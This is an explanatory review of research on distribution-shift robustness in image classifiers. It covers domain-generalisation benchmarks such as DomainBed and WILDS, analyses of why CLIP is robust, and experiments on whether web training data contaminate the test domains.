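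Under that rule, all nine methods scored between 51.5% and 52.0% on Colored MNIST, averaged over the three choices of test domain. A model that followed shape in two cases and colour in the other would score about the same, since the average of 75, 75 and 10 is 53. With the oracle, IRM reached 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. So IRM could find the stable feature, but choosing the right settings required labelled data from the test domain. IRM's lead on Colored MNIST also explains its small lead in the oracle column, since it is almost two points behind ordinary training on average across the other six datasets.

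Teney and colleagues object that choosing models by in-distribution accuracy discards the ones that do best out of distribution. This is a partly valid criticism of the results in the held-out-images column, but it doesn't explain the methods' poor results in general, because they gained almost nothing on average even when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose models by out-of-distribution accuracy.

The published version of DomainBed (2021) covers fourteen algorithms and 58,000 models. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz again found that no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point, and no gain was statistically significant. Many of these methods become ordinary training when the weight of their penalty is set to zero, so even a tie is weak evidence that they help. Ordinary training also slightly outperformed the best previously published results, averaging 81.9% against 81.6% over four datasets,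 although a specialised method led by 2.3 points on PACS. Its average was higher partly because DomainBed used a ResNet-50, while some earlier work had used the smaller ResNet-18. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that this does not refute the earlier papers, because the methods in those papers might improve with the same upgrades.

Salaudeen and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025 and cited several studies suggesting that no proposed method consistently outperforms ordinary training on DomainBed and WILDS.

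### The comparison on WILDS

Koh and colleagues compared ordinary training with CORAL, IRM and group DRO on WILDS, which has more realistic data. They used a separate OOD validation set to choose hyperparameters, for example photographs from cameras that appeared in neither the training set nor the test set. The measures differ between rows, but higher is always better.

| Dataset | Ordinary | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
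|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumour slides (Camelyon17) | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Cell images | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Molecules | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| Wheat heads | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| Online comments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Satellite images, land use | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Satellite images, wealth | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
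| Product reviews | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Code completion | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

Excluding the online comments, the specialised methods scored below ordinary training in 24 of 25 comparisons. Some of the differences are within the noise, but others are larger, such as on the cell images, where IRM scored more than 20 points below ordinary training.

The online comments are different because the shift is in-support, meaning that it only changes how often familiar kinds of input occur. The training data contain every combination of demographic group and label, though some are rare. Group DRO gives the neglected combinations more weight, and it raised accuracy on the worst one by 14 points, to 70.0%. CORAL and IRM also gained, but Koh and colleagues attribute this to their implementation, which trained the network on minority groups more often. The gains therefore probably came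 from the reweighting. It did not solve the problem, since 70.0% is still far below the 92.2% that ordinary training averaged over all comments.

### Were the benchmarks able to reward these methods?

One defence of the methods is that most of the leading datasets could not have shown their value. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that these datasets are misspecified because their shifts do not make spurious correlations harmful.

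Suppose researchers train a network on Colored MNIST with colour agreeing with the label 90% of the time, then test it with colour agreeing 80% of the time. After this shift, following colour still gives 80% accuracy, down from 90%, while a method that successfully ignores colour gets 75%. The method works as intended but loses to ordinary training, and it wins only if the agreement falls below 75%. If every useful correlation survives in the test set, even in weakened form, the model that uses all of them will always do better.

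Real applications can contain the harmful kind of shift. Sanmi Koyejo, one of Salaudeen's co-authors, described a medical example to Stanford HAI. A model trained to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays had learned to rely on chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. Such a model can miss the untreated patients who most need it. To find better tests, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change which correlations hold.

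This accounts for many of the negative results, and it applies to some parts of DomainBed more than others. The reversed subsets that OODSelect found made up about 30% of VLCS and a quarter of Terra Incognita, but a far smaller share of PACS; all three are DomainBed datasets. According to Salaudeen and colleagues, the Terra Incognita subset contained partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the images left out looked more like the training data, with bobcats centred in daylight. An average over the whole test set combines both kinds of image. Scoring the robustness methods on these subsets alone would directly test the defence.

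However, a method may not win even on a benchmark that could reward it. The objection hardly applies to Camelyon17, which does not show accuracy on the line, yet all three methods scored below ordinary training there. Their results varied by 6 to 8 points between training runs, so the ranking is uncertain, but they show no sign of a hidden advantage. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that even among benchmarks built around spurious correlations, the best methods on one do poorly on another. They concluded that some of these benchmarks do not measure performance meaningfully and that several methods are not robust enough for widespread use. They advise choosing a method with the benchmark most similar to one's own problem, rather than looking for one method that handles every shift.

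Adding training domains can also provide some of the robustness expected of a specialised method. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) tested this on Colored MNIST. The performance gap between the worst domain and the typical one remained wide after adding a training domain in which colour agreed with the label 70% of the time, but was much smaller after adding one in which colour usually disagreed with the label.

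Another criticism of DomainBed is that its protocol does not address the role of pretrained weights, which may carry information about the supposedly unseen domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) makes this objection and recommends using self-supervised weights and testing each model on several unseen domains. Every method in DomainBed's real-image tests started from the same ImageNet weights, so the comparison between them was fair. But because the strong baseline was a fine-tuned pretrained network, its accuracy can't be credited to ordinary training on the task's own data alone.

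The evidence available by early 2021 showed that the existing methods could not be relied on to make a classifier more accurate in unfamiliar domains than well-tuned ordinary training. This evidence was most convincing for new collections of photographs, new visual styles and new sources of data. There were too few tests to settle the matter for shifts that reverse a spurious correlation, and IRM's one large gain depended on information that its users would not have had. Reweighting known groups, as group DRO does, remained useful where the training data already contained the cases that mattered.

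## What made CLIP more robust than earlier image models?

Most robustness methods were designed to get more out of a fixed training set, whereas CLIP used a different one. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI collected CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs from public sources on the web. To cover many subjects, OpenAI searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, starting with every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. The text that came with the images served as labels, so nobody had to label them by hand.

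### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, which turn their inputs into vectors of the same length. Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict the caption of each image word by word. It learned slowly, probably because people write very different things about similar pictures. Training a model to match images with their texts was about four times as efficient as even a simplified form of word prediction that ignored word order.

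Each training step uses a batch of $N$ pairs. If $u_i$ is the vector for image $i$ and $w_j$ the vector for text $j$, their similarity is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\cos(u_i, w_j)}{T}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a number that CLIP also learns. Training minimises a contrastive loss, which rewards high similarity for true pairs and low similarity for false ones:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

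The first fraction is the probability that CLIP assigns to the right text for image $i$, and the second is the probability it assigns to the right image for text $i$. Suppose a photo has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 with the only other caption in the batch. At the starting temperature of 0.07, CLIP assigns the right caption a probability of 81%. The batches used in training had 32,768 pairs, so each contained more than a billion mismatched image-text combinations.

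Zero-shot classification uses the same comparison. Someone puts each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog", the text network turns the sentences into vectors, and CLIP picks the class whose vector is most similar to the image's. Averaging over 80 phrasings added 3.5 percentage points to accuracy on ImageNet. The best model reached 76.2%, about the same as the original ResNet-50, without training on any of ImageNet's labelled images. By their own account, Radford and colleagues repeatedly checked their scores on full validation sets while developing CLIP, so the test was not quite as strict as "zero-shot" suggests.

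### How much more robust it was

Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on the seven natural shifts that Taori and colleagues had used. On average, a ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes on these as on ImageNet. All the zero-shot CLIP models had much higher effective robustness, and they reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%. For example, if an ordinary model fell from 76% on ImageNet to 36% under shift, a CLIP model with the same ImageNet accuracy and a 75% smaller gap would score 66% under shift.

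CLIP's improvement on ImageNet-V2 is smaller but in some ways more impressive, because robustness methods had hardly helped there. Its accuracy fell by about 6 points instead of the usual 12, according to Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

Some of CLIP's advantage comes from the freedom to choose its classes. An ordinary ImageNet classifier has no "person" class, so to score it on a video dataset with one, researchers had to pool its predictions for baseball players, bridegrooms and scuba divers. With CLIP, they could use "person" as a class directly. Giving CLIP each dataset's own class names raised its average effective robustness by 5 points, though most of the gain came from a few datasets.

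Radford and colleagues were unsure what caused the rest. They thought it reasonable to expect a model with no ImageNet training to be more robust, because it can't learn correlations that hold only in ImageNet, and most of the advantage did disappear when they fitted a classifier to ImageNet's training images. But they warned that the large, varied dataset or the use of language could also be responsible.

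### Five possible causes

Fang and colleagues tried to separate five possible explanations for CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the distribution it came from, language during training, language at test time (the prompts), and the contrastive loss.

"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" ruled out training set size as the cause without a new experiment. It cited an earlier finding that networks trained on random subsets of a dataset stay on the same line relating standard accuracy to accuracy under distribution shift. Language was harder to test because CLIP had learned from text and also from different images than earlier models. Separating the two effects required one set of images with both ordinary labels and the text people had written about them.

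Many of ImageNet's photographs came from Flickr, and an early release listed their web addresses, so Fang and colleagues could retrieve the original titles, descriptions and tags. A photograph of a payphone, for example, is titled "A Phone Call at Night". The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images, a little over a third of the standard ImageNet training set. For 94% of them, the text includes the name of the image's ImageNet class.

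They then trained one image network on the text with CLIP's loss and another of the same kind on the class labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, all images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels, 30% of images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Labels, 40% of images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
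| Labels, all images | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |

The first three rows are the fair comparison because their ImageNet accuracy is similar. If training on text made a network more robust, the first row should be clearly ahead on the shifted sets, but it is ahead only on ObjectNet and is behind on sketches. The text-trained networks followed roughly the same line as the label-trained ones, far below OpenAI's CLIP.

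Half a million captions may be too few for a model to learn much from language, so Fang and colleagues also started training with the text network from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already been trained on all 400 million image-text pairs. With that network frozen, ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5% to 38.3%, but effective robustness did not improve.

The prompts and the contrastive loss also failed to explain CLIP's robustness. In more than a hundred experiments with a trained CLIP model, Fang and colleagues changed the phrasing, the synonyms and the number of templates, and surrounded the class name with random words. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, as mixing in random guesses would. Networks trained on ImageNet pictures with other contrastive losses had little or no effective robustness. Masked autoencoders, which learn without a contrastive loss, had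 somewhat more, for reasons Fang and colleagues could not explain, but were still much less robust than CLIP.

Fang and colleagues tested the remaining explanation, the training distribution, more directly. CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million Flickr images with English text, are more robust than ImageNet models. The researchers trained a network on the YFCC images without their text, using SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to recognise that two altered copies come from the same picture. They then fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose text contained exactly one ImageNet class name, using that name as the label. They found these names by searching for matching words, without a language model.

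The network reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on the same collection with all its captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%. Each kept about 53% of its ImageNet accuracy on the shifted sets, and their effective robustness was similar.

Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution explains nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Language helped indirectly, by making it possible to train on varied images without paying people to label them. The training distribution is the best-supported explanation, but for OpenAI's own model the case rests partly on ruling out other explanations, because the 400 million training pairs are private and outside researchers could not change them and retrain the model. Fang and colleagues also attributed the gain to the data's greater diversity, although they compared datasets without measuring diversity.

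### More data or different data

CLIP was trained on more data than earlier image models, and on different data. These changes have different effects, but people often credit both to scale. More data of the same kind raises a model's accuracy and moves it along the line relating accuracy on the standard test set to accuracy under distribution shift, while different data can put it on a higher line.

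*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) collects results that illustrate the difference. The last column gives the share of ImageNet accuracy that each model kept under natural distribution shifts.

| Model | Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, part of ImageNet | under 1.3 million | 36.7% | 27% |
| CLIP-style ResNet-50, captioned web images | 12 million | 36.0% | 72% |
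| OpenAI's CLIP, ResNet-50 | 400 million | 59.8% | 71% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, large vision transformer | 400 million | 75.5% | 94% |
| Large vision transformer without captions | 300 million | 85.2% | 66% |

The first two models were about equally accurate on ImageNet, but the one trained on web images kept far more of that accuracy under distribution shift. With the same type of network, increasing the training set from 12 million to 400 million web images greatly improved accuracy but did not increase the share kept. The last model was trained on 300 million images and kept the second-lowest share in the table. This isn't a controlled experiment, because the models differ in more than their data.

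Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) ran a controlled experiment in *Quality Not Quantity*. They trained CLIP models with the same network design on six sources of image-text pairs, using between 5 and 15 million pairs from each: Flickr (YFCC), two collections from general web pages (LAION and Conceptual Captions), Reddit, Wikipedia and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. The relationship between ImageNet accuracy and ImageNet-V2 accuracy was the same for all six sources. On the other shifts, the relationship varied by source, and no source was best on all of them. Shutterstock was best for sketches and Reddit for ObjectNet.

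Combining data sources did not combine their strengths, which suggests that variety alone was not enough. When Nguyen and colleagues mixed 7.5 million pairs from YFCC with 7.5 million from LAION, the resulting line fell between those of the two sources. Doubling the mixture to 30 million pairs made the models more accurate but left them on almost the same line. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's position to the other's.

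They explain this with a simple two-class model, similar to the Gaussian one that produces accuracy on the line. The training data have a direction $v$ that separates the classes, and test set $k$ has its own direction $v_k$ and a ratio of signal to noise $q_k$. For a linear classifier, the rescaled accuracy is approximately

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_k) = c\,q_k\cos(v_k, v)$$

The factor $c$ grows with the number of training examples and also depends on the training method, but it is the same for both test sets. Dividing one equation by the other removes it and leaves the slope of the line:

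$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2)}{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1)} = \frac{q_2\cos(v_2, v)}{q_1\cos(v_1, v)}$$

A larger dataset increases $c$ and moves a model along the line. Only a different kind of data, which changes $v$, can change the line's slope. Mixing data from two sources gives a direction between theirs, and Nguyen and colleagues prove that the resulting slope is also between the slopes for the two sources.

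More diverse data did not always make models more robust. Training on web data raised models above the ImageNet line, but adding another source to the best one for a given shift lowered robustness to that shift. Nguyen and colleagues advise testing each source separately and taking more data from the better ones, instead of sampling from everything available. Their models were small compared with CLIP, and they infer from earlier evidence of stable trends that the results would hold for larger ones.

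A large training set was still necessary in practice. The model trained on 12 million web images kept a good share of its accuracy under distribution shift, but it misclassified almost two out of three ImageNet images, so nobody would use it.

### The dispute about captions

Feuer and colleagues, by contrast, recommended treating both image-text training and a dataset of at least 400 million pairs as prerequisites for robustness. In their meta-analysis, they called a model robust if it scored at least 75% on ImageNet and kept at least 90% of its accuracy under natural shift. Of more than 200 models, only CLIP and two Google models, ALIGN and BASIC, qualified, and all three had both features.

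This evidence doesn't establish the cause, because the three models combined captions, web data and large scale, and any of these could account for the result. The 75% threshold also all but rules out small training sets, since a CLIP model trained on 12 million pairs can't reach it, however little accuracy it loses under shift.

Feuer, Joshi and Hegde then tested captions more directly in *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners* (2022). They compared models trained with CLIP's loss to ordinary classifiers whose labels came from class names in the captions. The classifiers were sometimes more robust when trained on LAION or Conceptual Captions, but always less robust when trained on YFCC.

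The YFCC result is evidence against the claim that only the images matter. A model trained with CLIP's loss and an ordinary classifier were compared on the same 2.2 million images, chosen because their captions contained a class name. The CLIP model reached 16.7% accuracy on ImageNet and kept 65% of that under distribution shift, while the classifier reached 15.1% and kept 56%. Part of the difference in the share kept is due to accuracy, since more accurate models usually keep a larger share. The choice of images mattered at least as much as the loss, since a CLIP model trained on a random 2 million YFCC images kept only 45%.

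Feuer and colleagues concluded that the loss and the way researchers filter the data interact, and contribute more to robustness than earlier work had shown. They also warned against extending trends from weak models to strong ones when the loss changes, and many of Fang and colleagues' comparisons used models with less than 50% accuracy. The finding about filtering fits Fang and colleagues' explanation well, because filtering changes which images a model sees. But Fang and colleagues may have underestimated the effect of the loss. The direction of that effect varies between datasets, so it is unlikely to be the main cause of CLIP's robustness.

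Later work on larger models mostly supports the data explanation. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) found that 16 zero-shot CLIP models trained on six web datasets were robust, whereas CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions typically lost more than half of their accuracy under shift. Both groups of models represented many distinct visual concepts internally. Crabbé and colleagues suspect that this variety comes from the language, but it evidently did not make the ImageNet-Captions models robust.

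### A different baseline

All these results measure robustness relative to ImageNet accuracy. That is in-distribution accuracy for a network trained on ImageNet, but not for CLIP, which was trained on other data.

Suppose, for example, that the two test sets are equally noisy, and one training source has a cosine of 0.9 with ImageNet and 0.45 with sketches. By the formula above, the slope is 0.5, and a model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet gets 66% on sketches. A second source has the same cosine with sketches but only 0.6 with ImageNet. Its slope is 0.75, so a model with 80% on ImageNet gets 74% on sketches. The second model appears about 7 points more robust, although its training images are no closer to sketches. It does better because it needed more training to reach 80% on ImageNet, and the extra training also helped with sketches.

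In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), Shi, Carlini and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They built a second in-distribution test set from YFCC images, again taking labels from the captions. When they plotted ImageNet-V2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the models trained on YFCC were mostly above those trained on ImageNet, but the order reversed when they plotted it against YFCC accuracy instead.

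They therefore replaced the line with a plane that predicts OOD accuracy from both in-distribution accuracies, $a_1$ and $a_2$:

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(a_1, a_2) = w_1\,\mathrm{logit}(a_1) + w_2\,\mathrm{logit}(a_2) + b$$

The plane was fitted to models trained on ImageNet, on web data and on mixtures of the two. The table shows the average effective robustness, in points, of 14 CLIP models trained on up to 15 million LAION image-text pairs.

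| Shifted test set | Baseline from ImageNet only | Baseline from ImageNet and LAION |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 4.24 | 1.77 |
| Average | 5.96 | 0.00 |

For models trained on YFCC, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.77. The plane also fits much better, with $R^2$ on ImageNet-R rising from 0.216 to 0.982 for the ImageNet and LAION models together. Some gains remained in models trained by others, which Shi and colleagues downloaded but did not use to fit the plane. For the CLIP models in this group trained on LAION, the gain on ImageNet-R was still 7.5 points, down from 39.8, but the average over the four sets fell from 22.6 to 1.3.

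The method requires known training data, so Shi and colleagues could not apply it to OpenAI's CLIP. It also assumes that the two in-distribution sets resemble each other more than they resemble the shifted sets. The advantage could also be expected to vanish because a model does well on LAION's test images by having learned from LAION, so a baseline that includes this score already contains much of what the broader data contributed. Crabbé and colleagues acknowledged the result but kept ImageNet as their reference.

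In practice, a zero-shot CLIP model will still usually do better on sketches or on objects in unusual places than another model with the same ImageNet accuracy. For someone choosing a model, it doesn't matter which baseline makes this look surprising. Shi and colleagues' result undermines the stronger claim that CLIP's training produces networks that generalise further beyond their own data. Here they agree with Fang and colleagues that CLIP's advantage comes from its training data.

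Radford and colleagues had said much the same about their own model. Zero-shot CLIP scored 88% on MNIST's handwritten digits, less than logistic regression on the raw pixels. They searched the 400 million training pairs and found almost no images like these digits. They wrote that CLIP does little about brittle generalisation and instead "tries to circumvent the problem" by training on data so varied that every input will be familiar.

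## Had CLIP already seen the test domains?

If CLIP does well because its training data cover almost every kind of image, the standard test sets may not contain anything unfamiliar to it. Researchers built ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R to differ from ImageNet's photographs, but these test sets may still resemble CLIP's training data, which came from the web, where drawings and cartoons are common.

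The training data could overlap with the test set in two ways. It may contain copies of the test images, which a model can memorise. It may also contain other images in the style or domain that is meant to be new to the model, which is domain contamination. For example, a model trained on a million sketches, none of them from ImageNet-Sketch, can't have memorised the test images but has still learned from sketches.

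### Removing the closest matches

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION-400M, a public dataset of web images and captions, for copies and close matches of test images. About 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images had a near duplicate there, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches that had duplicates in training, but only 35% of those whose nearest training image was a poor match.

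Deleting only the duplicates would have left many images that were almost as close, so they used a stricter rule. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, measuring similarity by the cosine between the vectors that a CLIP model assigns to the two images. They then deleted every web image that was more similar to the test image than that ImageNet image was. For example, if the nearest ImageNet photograph to a test sketch had a similarity of 0.6, they deleted every web image whose similarity to the sketch was above 0.6. The remaining web data were no closer to the test set than ImageNet was.

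"Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?" trained new CLIP models on a 200-million-image version of LAION-400M, after removing close matches to the test images and adding ImageNet's training images. Removing 8.3 million images lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%, and removing 5.7 million lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R from 72.9% to 69.5%. On the other four test sets, the same procedure changed accuracy by less than half a point. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would be expected to score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so close matches explain only about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage there.

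This ruled out copying as the main explanation, but it did little to address domain contamination. The rule removed a sketch of a dog if it closely resembled one in the test set, but left most other sketches in place. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this. Removing a whole domain would have required a nearly perfect classifier for it, and they were unsure what the domain should include, for instance whether a tattoo counts as a sketch.

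### Training without drawings

A year later, part of the same group built such a classifier for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They classed images as natural if they preserved fine texture, as renditions if they flattened or simplified it, as sketches, paintings and clip art do, and as ambiguous if they mixed the two or fitted neither. One researcher labelled 19,000 random web images by hand. Two others relabelled 3,000 of them, and the majority vote agreed with the original label 93% of the time.

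They trained one classifier to find natural images and another to find renditions, and set both to accept an image only at a confidence level that gave 98% precision on held-out examples. These strict thresholds left almost two thirds of the 200 million web images unassigned and produced sets of 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. When they ran the classifiers on the data left over from the 2023 experiment, they found that at least 6.4% of the images, or about 12 million, were renditions.

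The test sets also needed cleaning, because in a hand-labelled sample of 1,000 images from DomainNet's "painting" style, 101 were natural images and 104 were ambiguous. The table shows average accuracy (%) on the cleaned test sets for CLIP models that were each trained from scratch on 57 million images.

| Training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
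| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a point. The first two rows are the best comparison, because both training sets are the same size and neither includes the ambiguous images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not match the objects shown in the two collections, so the renditions may have added new objects as well as new styles. New objects are unlikely to explain the doubling, since accuracy on natural images barely changed.

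Training on more natural images did not close the gap. The researchers compared a model trained only on natural images with one trained on the same number of random web images, at sizes from 4 million to 57 million images. On most rendition test sets, the natural-image model was about 0.4 times as accurate as the other at every size. The researchers expect the same at larger scales, and the steady ratio supports this, but OpenAI's CLIP was trained on seven times as many images as their largest model.

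The models trained without renditions were about as robust on renditions as networks trained on ImageNet. On the photographs in ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, they had the same effective robustness as models trained on unfiltered web data. So having renditions in its training data explains CLIP's advantage on drawings and paintings, but not its advantage on new collections of photographs. The advantage on photographs may also come from coverage, since web photographs probably show objects in more settings than ImageNet's do, but this experiment didn't test that by removing particular settings or viewpoints. The paper's claim that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization" is therefore broader than its evidence.

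The models did learn something about renditions from natural images. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance with hundreds of classes, and models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The paper contradicts itself on the best mixture. The main text gives one to three natural images per rendition, but a figure caption gives one to three renditions per natural image, so the two agree only on an equal mixture.

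### New styles and new combinations

Training on natural images alone is a harsh test, because a model that sees only one style has no reason to learn what stays the same when the style changes. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, therefore trained CLIP models on several styles and withheld another. To a base of mostly natural images they added pictures from DomainNet's other five styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches. They kept the size of the training set comparable throughout and always tested on the same classes. These are the results when the test images were sketches:

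| Added to the natural images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| The four other styles | 30.1% |
| The four other styles, and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| The four other styles, and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| The four other styles, and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

Training on the four other styles, with no DomainNet sketches, closed 43% of the gap between the first and last rows. The model did generalise to a new style, but it was still 14 points behind one that had trained on sketches of the tested classes. For clip art, the remaining gap was 9 points.

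Training on sketches of other DomainNet classes made the model slightly worse. Kempf and colleagues suspected that a model trained on sketches of cats but not dogs may learn to associate sketches with cats, and so label a sketched dog as a cat. To check this, they trained instead on sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers in the test. Accuracy rose to 36.9%, which closes 70% of the gap. Covering only part of a domain can therefore lower accuracy, depending on which classes are included.

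Compositional generalisation, the ability to combine a familiar object with a familiar style, may explain the 2023 pruning result. After the pruning, CLIP could still learn what sketches look like from other sketches and what dogs look like from photographs. Kempf and colleagues propose this explanation but say that other factors need to be ruled out first.

The ability failed almost completely on quick drawings. A model classified 50.7% of them correctly for classes it had seen drawn this way, but only 1.7% for other classes. Removing every mention of style from the captions did not help. Quick drawings shared fewer of the network's important neurons with other styles, so what the model had learned from photographs of an object probably helped little with recognizing a quick drawing of it. The base datasets in these experiments had at most about 10 million images, and web-scale training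 might do better.

There is some evidence from larger models for combinations of objects. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested CLIP models on pictures of objects that never occurred together in their training data, although each occurred separately. When the task was to find the picture that matched a caption, the models did about as well on these as on familiar combinations. Their success depended on how often each object $o_i$ occurred in the training data, summarised by the geometric mean of the frequencies:

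$$f_{\mathrm{avg}} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} f(o_i)\Big)^{1/n}$$

If one object occurs in a million training pairs and the other in 100, the geometric mean is 10,000. Collecting 900 more examples of the rare object raises the mean as much as collecting nine million more of the common one. The training data therefore doesn't need to include every combination, but every component has to be common enough. This is difficult for rare things, because earlier work that Wiedemer and colleagues cite found that steady gains on a concept require exponentially more data.

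### Does coverage count as robustness?

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that domain generalisation remains unsolved even with very large datasets, and that contaminated tests had hidden this. One can also read the same numbers as a success, because someone who needs a model to recognise drawings can train it on drawings, and it hardly matters that the model would have failed without them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had itself suggested training on many distributions.

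Both readings accept the experimental results but disagree about what a good score on ImageNet-Sketch shows. The score is good evidence that a web-trained model will handle more sketches, but not that it will handle a style missing from the web. The model trained on random web images scored 39.6% on renditions. Treating that score as its accuracy on new styles in general would greatly overestimate how well the same network does when renditions are new to it.

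However, web-trained models can also work outside their training data. The blur, noise and compression damage in ImageNet-C are all common on the web, so Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, designed six distortions that should be very rare there, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or cutting it into bent vertical lines. They tested 58 models and 19 people on sorting the distorted images into 16 classes, and the best models matched or beat the best people. This counts against the view that good OOD scores come only from familiarity with the test domain, although the distorted objects were ordinary and accuracy varied widely between models.

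Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to make a trained CLIP model forget a set of domains, which takes much less compute than retraining it. They trained it to represent DomainNet's images like random noise while continuing to train it on 595,000 ordinary image-caption pairs. Compared with the continued training alone, accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell from 57.2% to 45.5%. Average accuracy on 33 other datasets also fell, from 49.7% to 45.5%, so the procedure is only a rough substitute for leaving the domains out of the training data.

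Their next result suggests that robustness methods may still be useful where coverage is missing. After ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet and the caption data, the altered model averaged 49.0% on the 33 datasets. DANN, an older method that trains the network not to represent the domain, gave 47.5%. Their own method, which lets the network represent style but discourages the classifier from using it, gave 52.1%. It also trains on 4,096 generated pictures in 512 styles, which is a form of coverage, but adding these pictures and their descriptions without the step that separates out style gave only 49.1%.

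Covering the expected inputs in the training data is a reasonable solution for services whose inputs resemble what people already post online, such as image search or sorting a shop's product photographs. Operators can add examples of whatever the model gets wrong, and a first mistake usually does little harm. Coverage could also work for tumour slides, but a web crawl probably won't supply enough of them, so someone would have to collect slides from many hospitals and check that they include the stains and scanners in use. Users can't make this check if the training data are private, and a high score on a public test set can't replace it.

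The more pessimistic reading fits systems that must work the first time they encounter something new. A driving system may encounter a type of vehicle released after it was trained, and a diagnostic model may receive images from a new scanner or of a new disease. These are out-of-support shifts, which involve inputs the training data could not have contained. Developers also can't collect in advance the inputs an attacker will design after studying the finished model. Training data could in principle cover some rare events, but too few recorded examples may exist, and developers may not think to look for them.

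## Which distribution shifts does pretraining leave unsolved?

A model can also fail on kinds of input that its training data contain, if those data are biased. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, illustrate this with a classifier that tells cats from dogs. In its training photographs, 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, so the classifier will probably use the setting as a clue. It does badly on photographs with the opposite pattern, even though it trained on some indoor dogs and outdoor cats.

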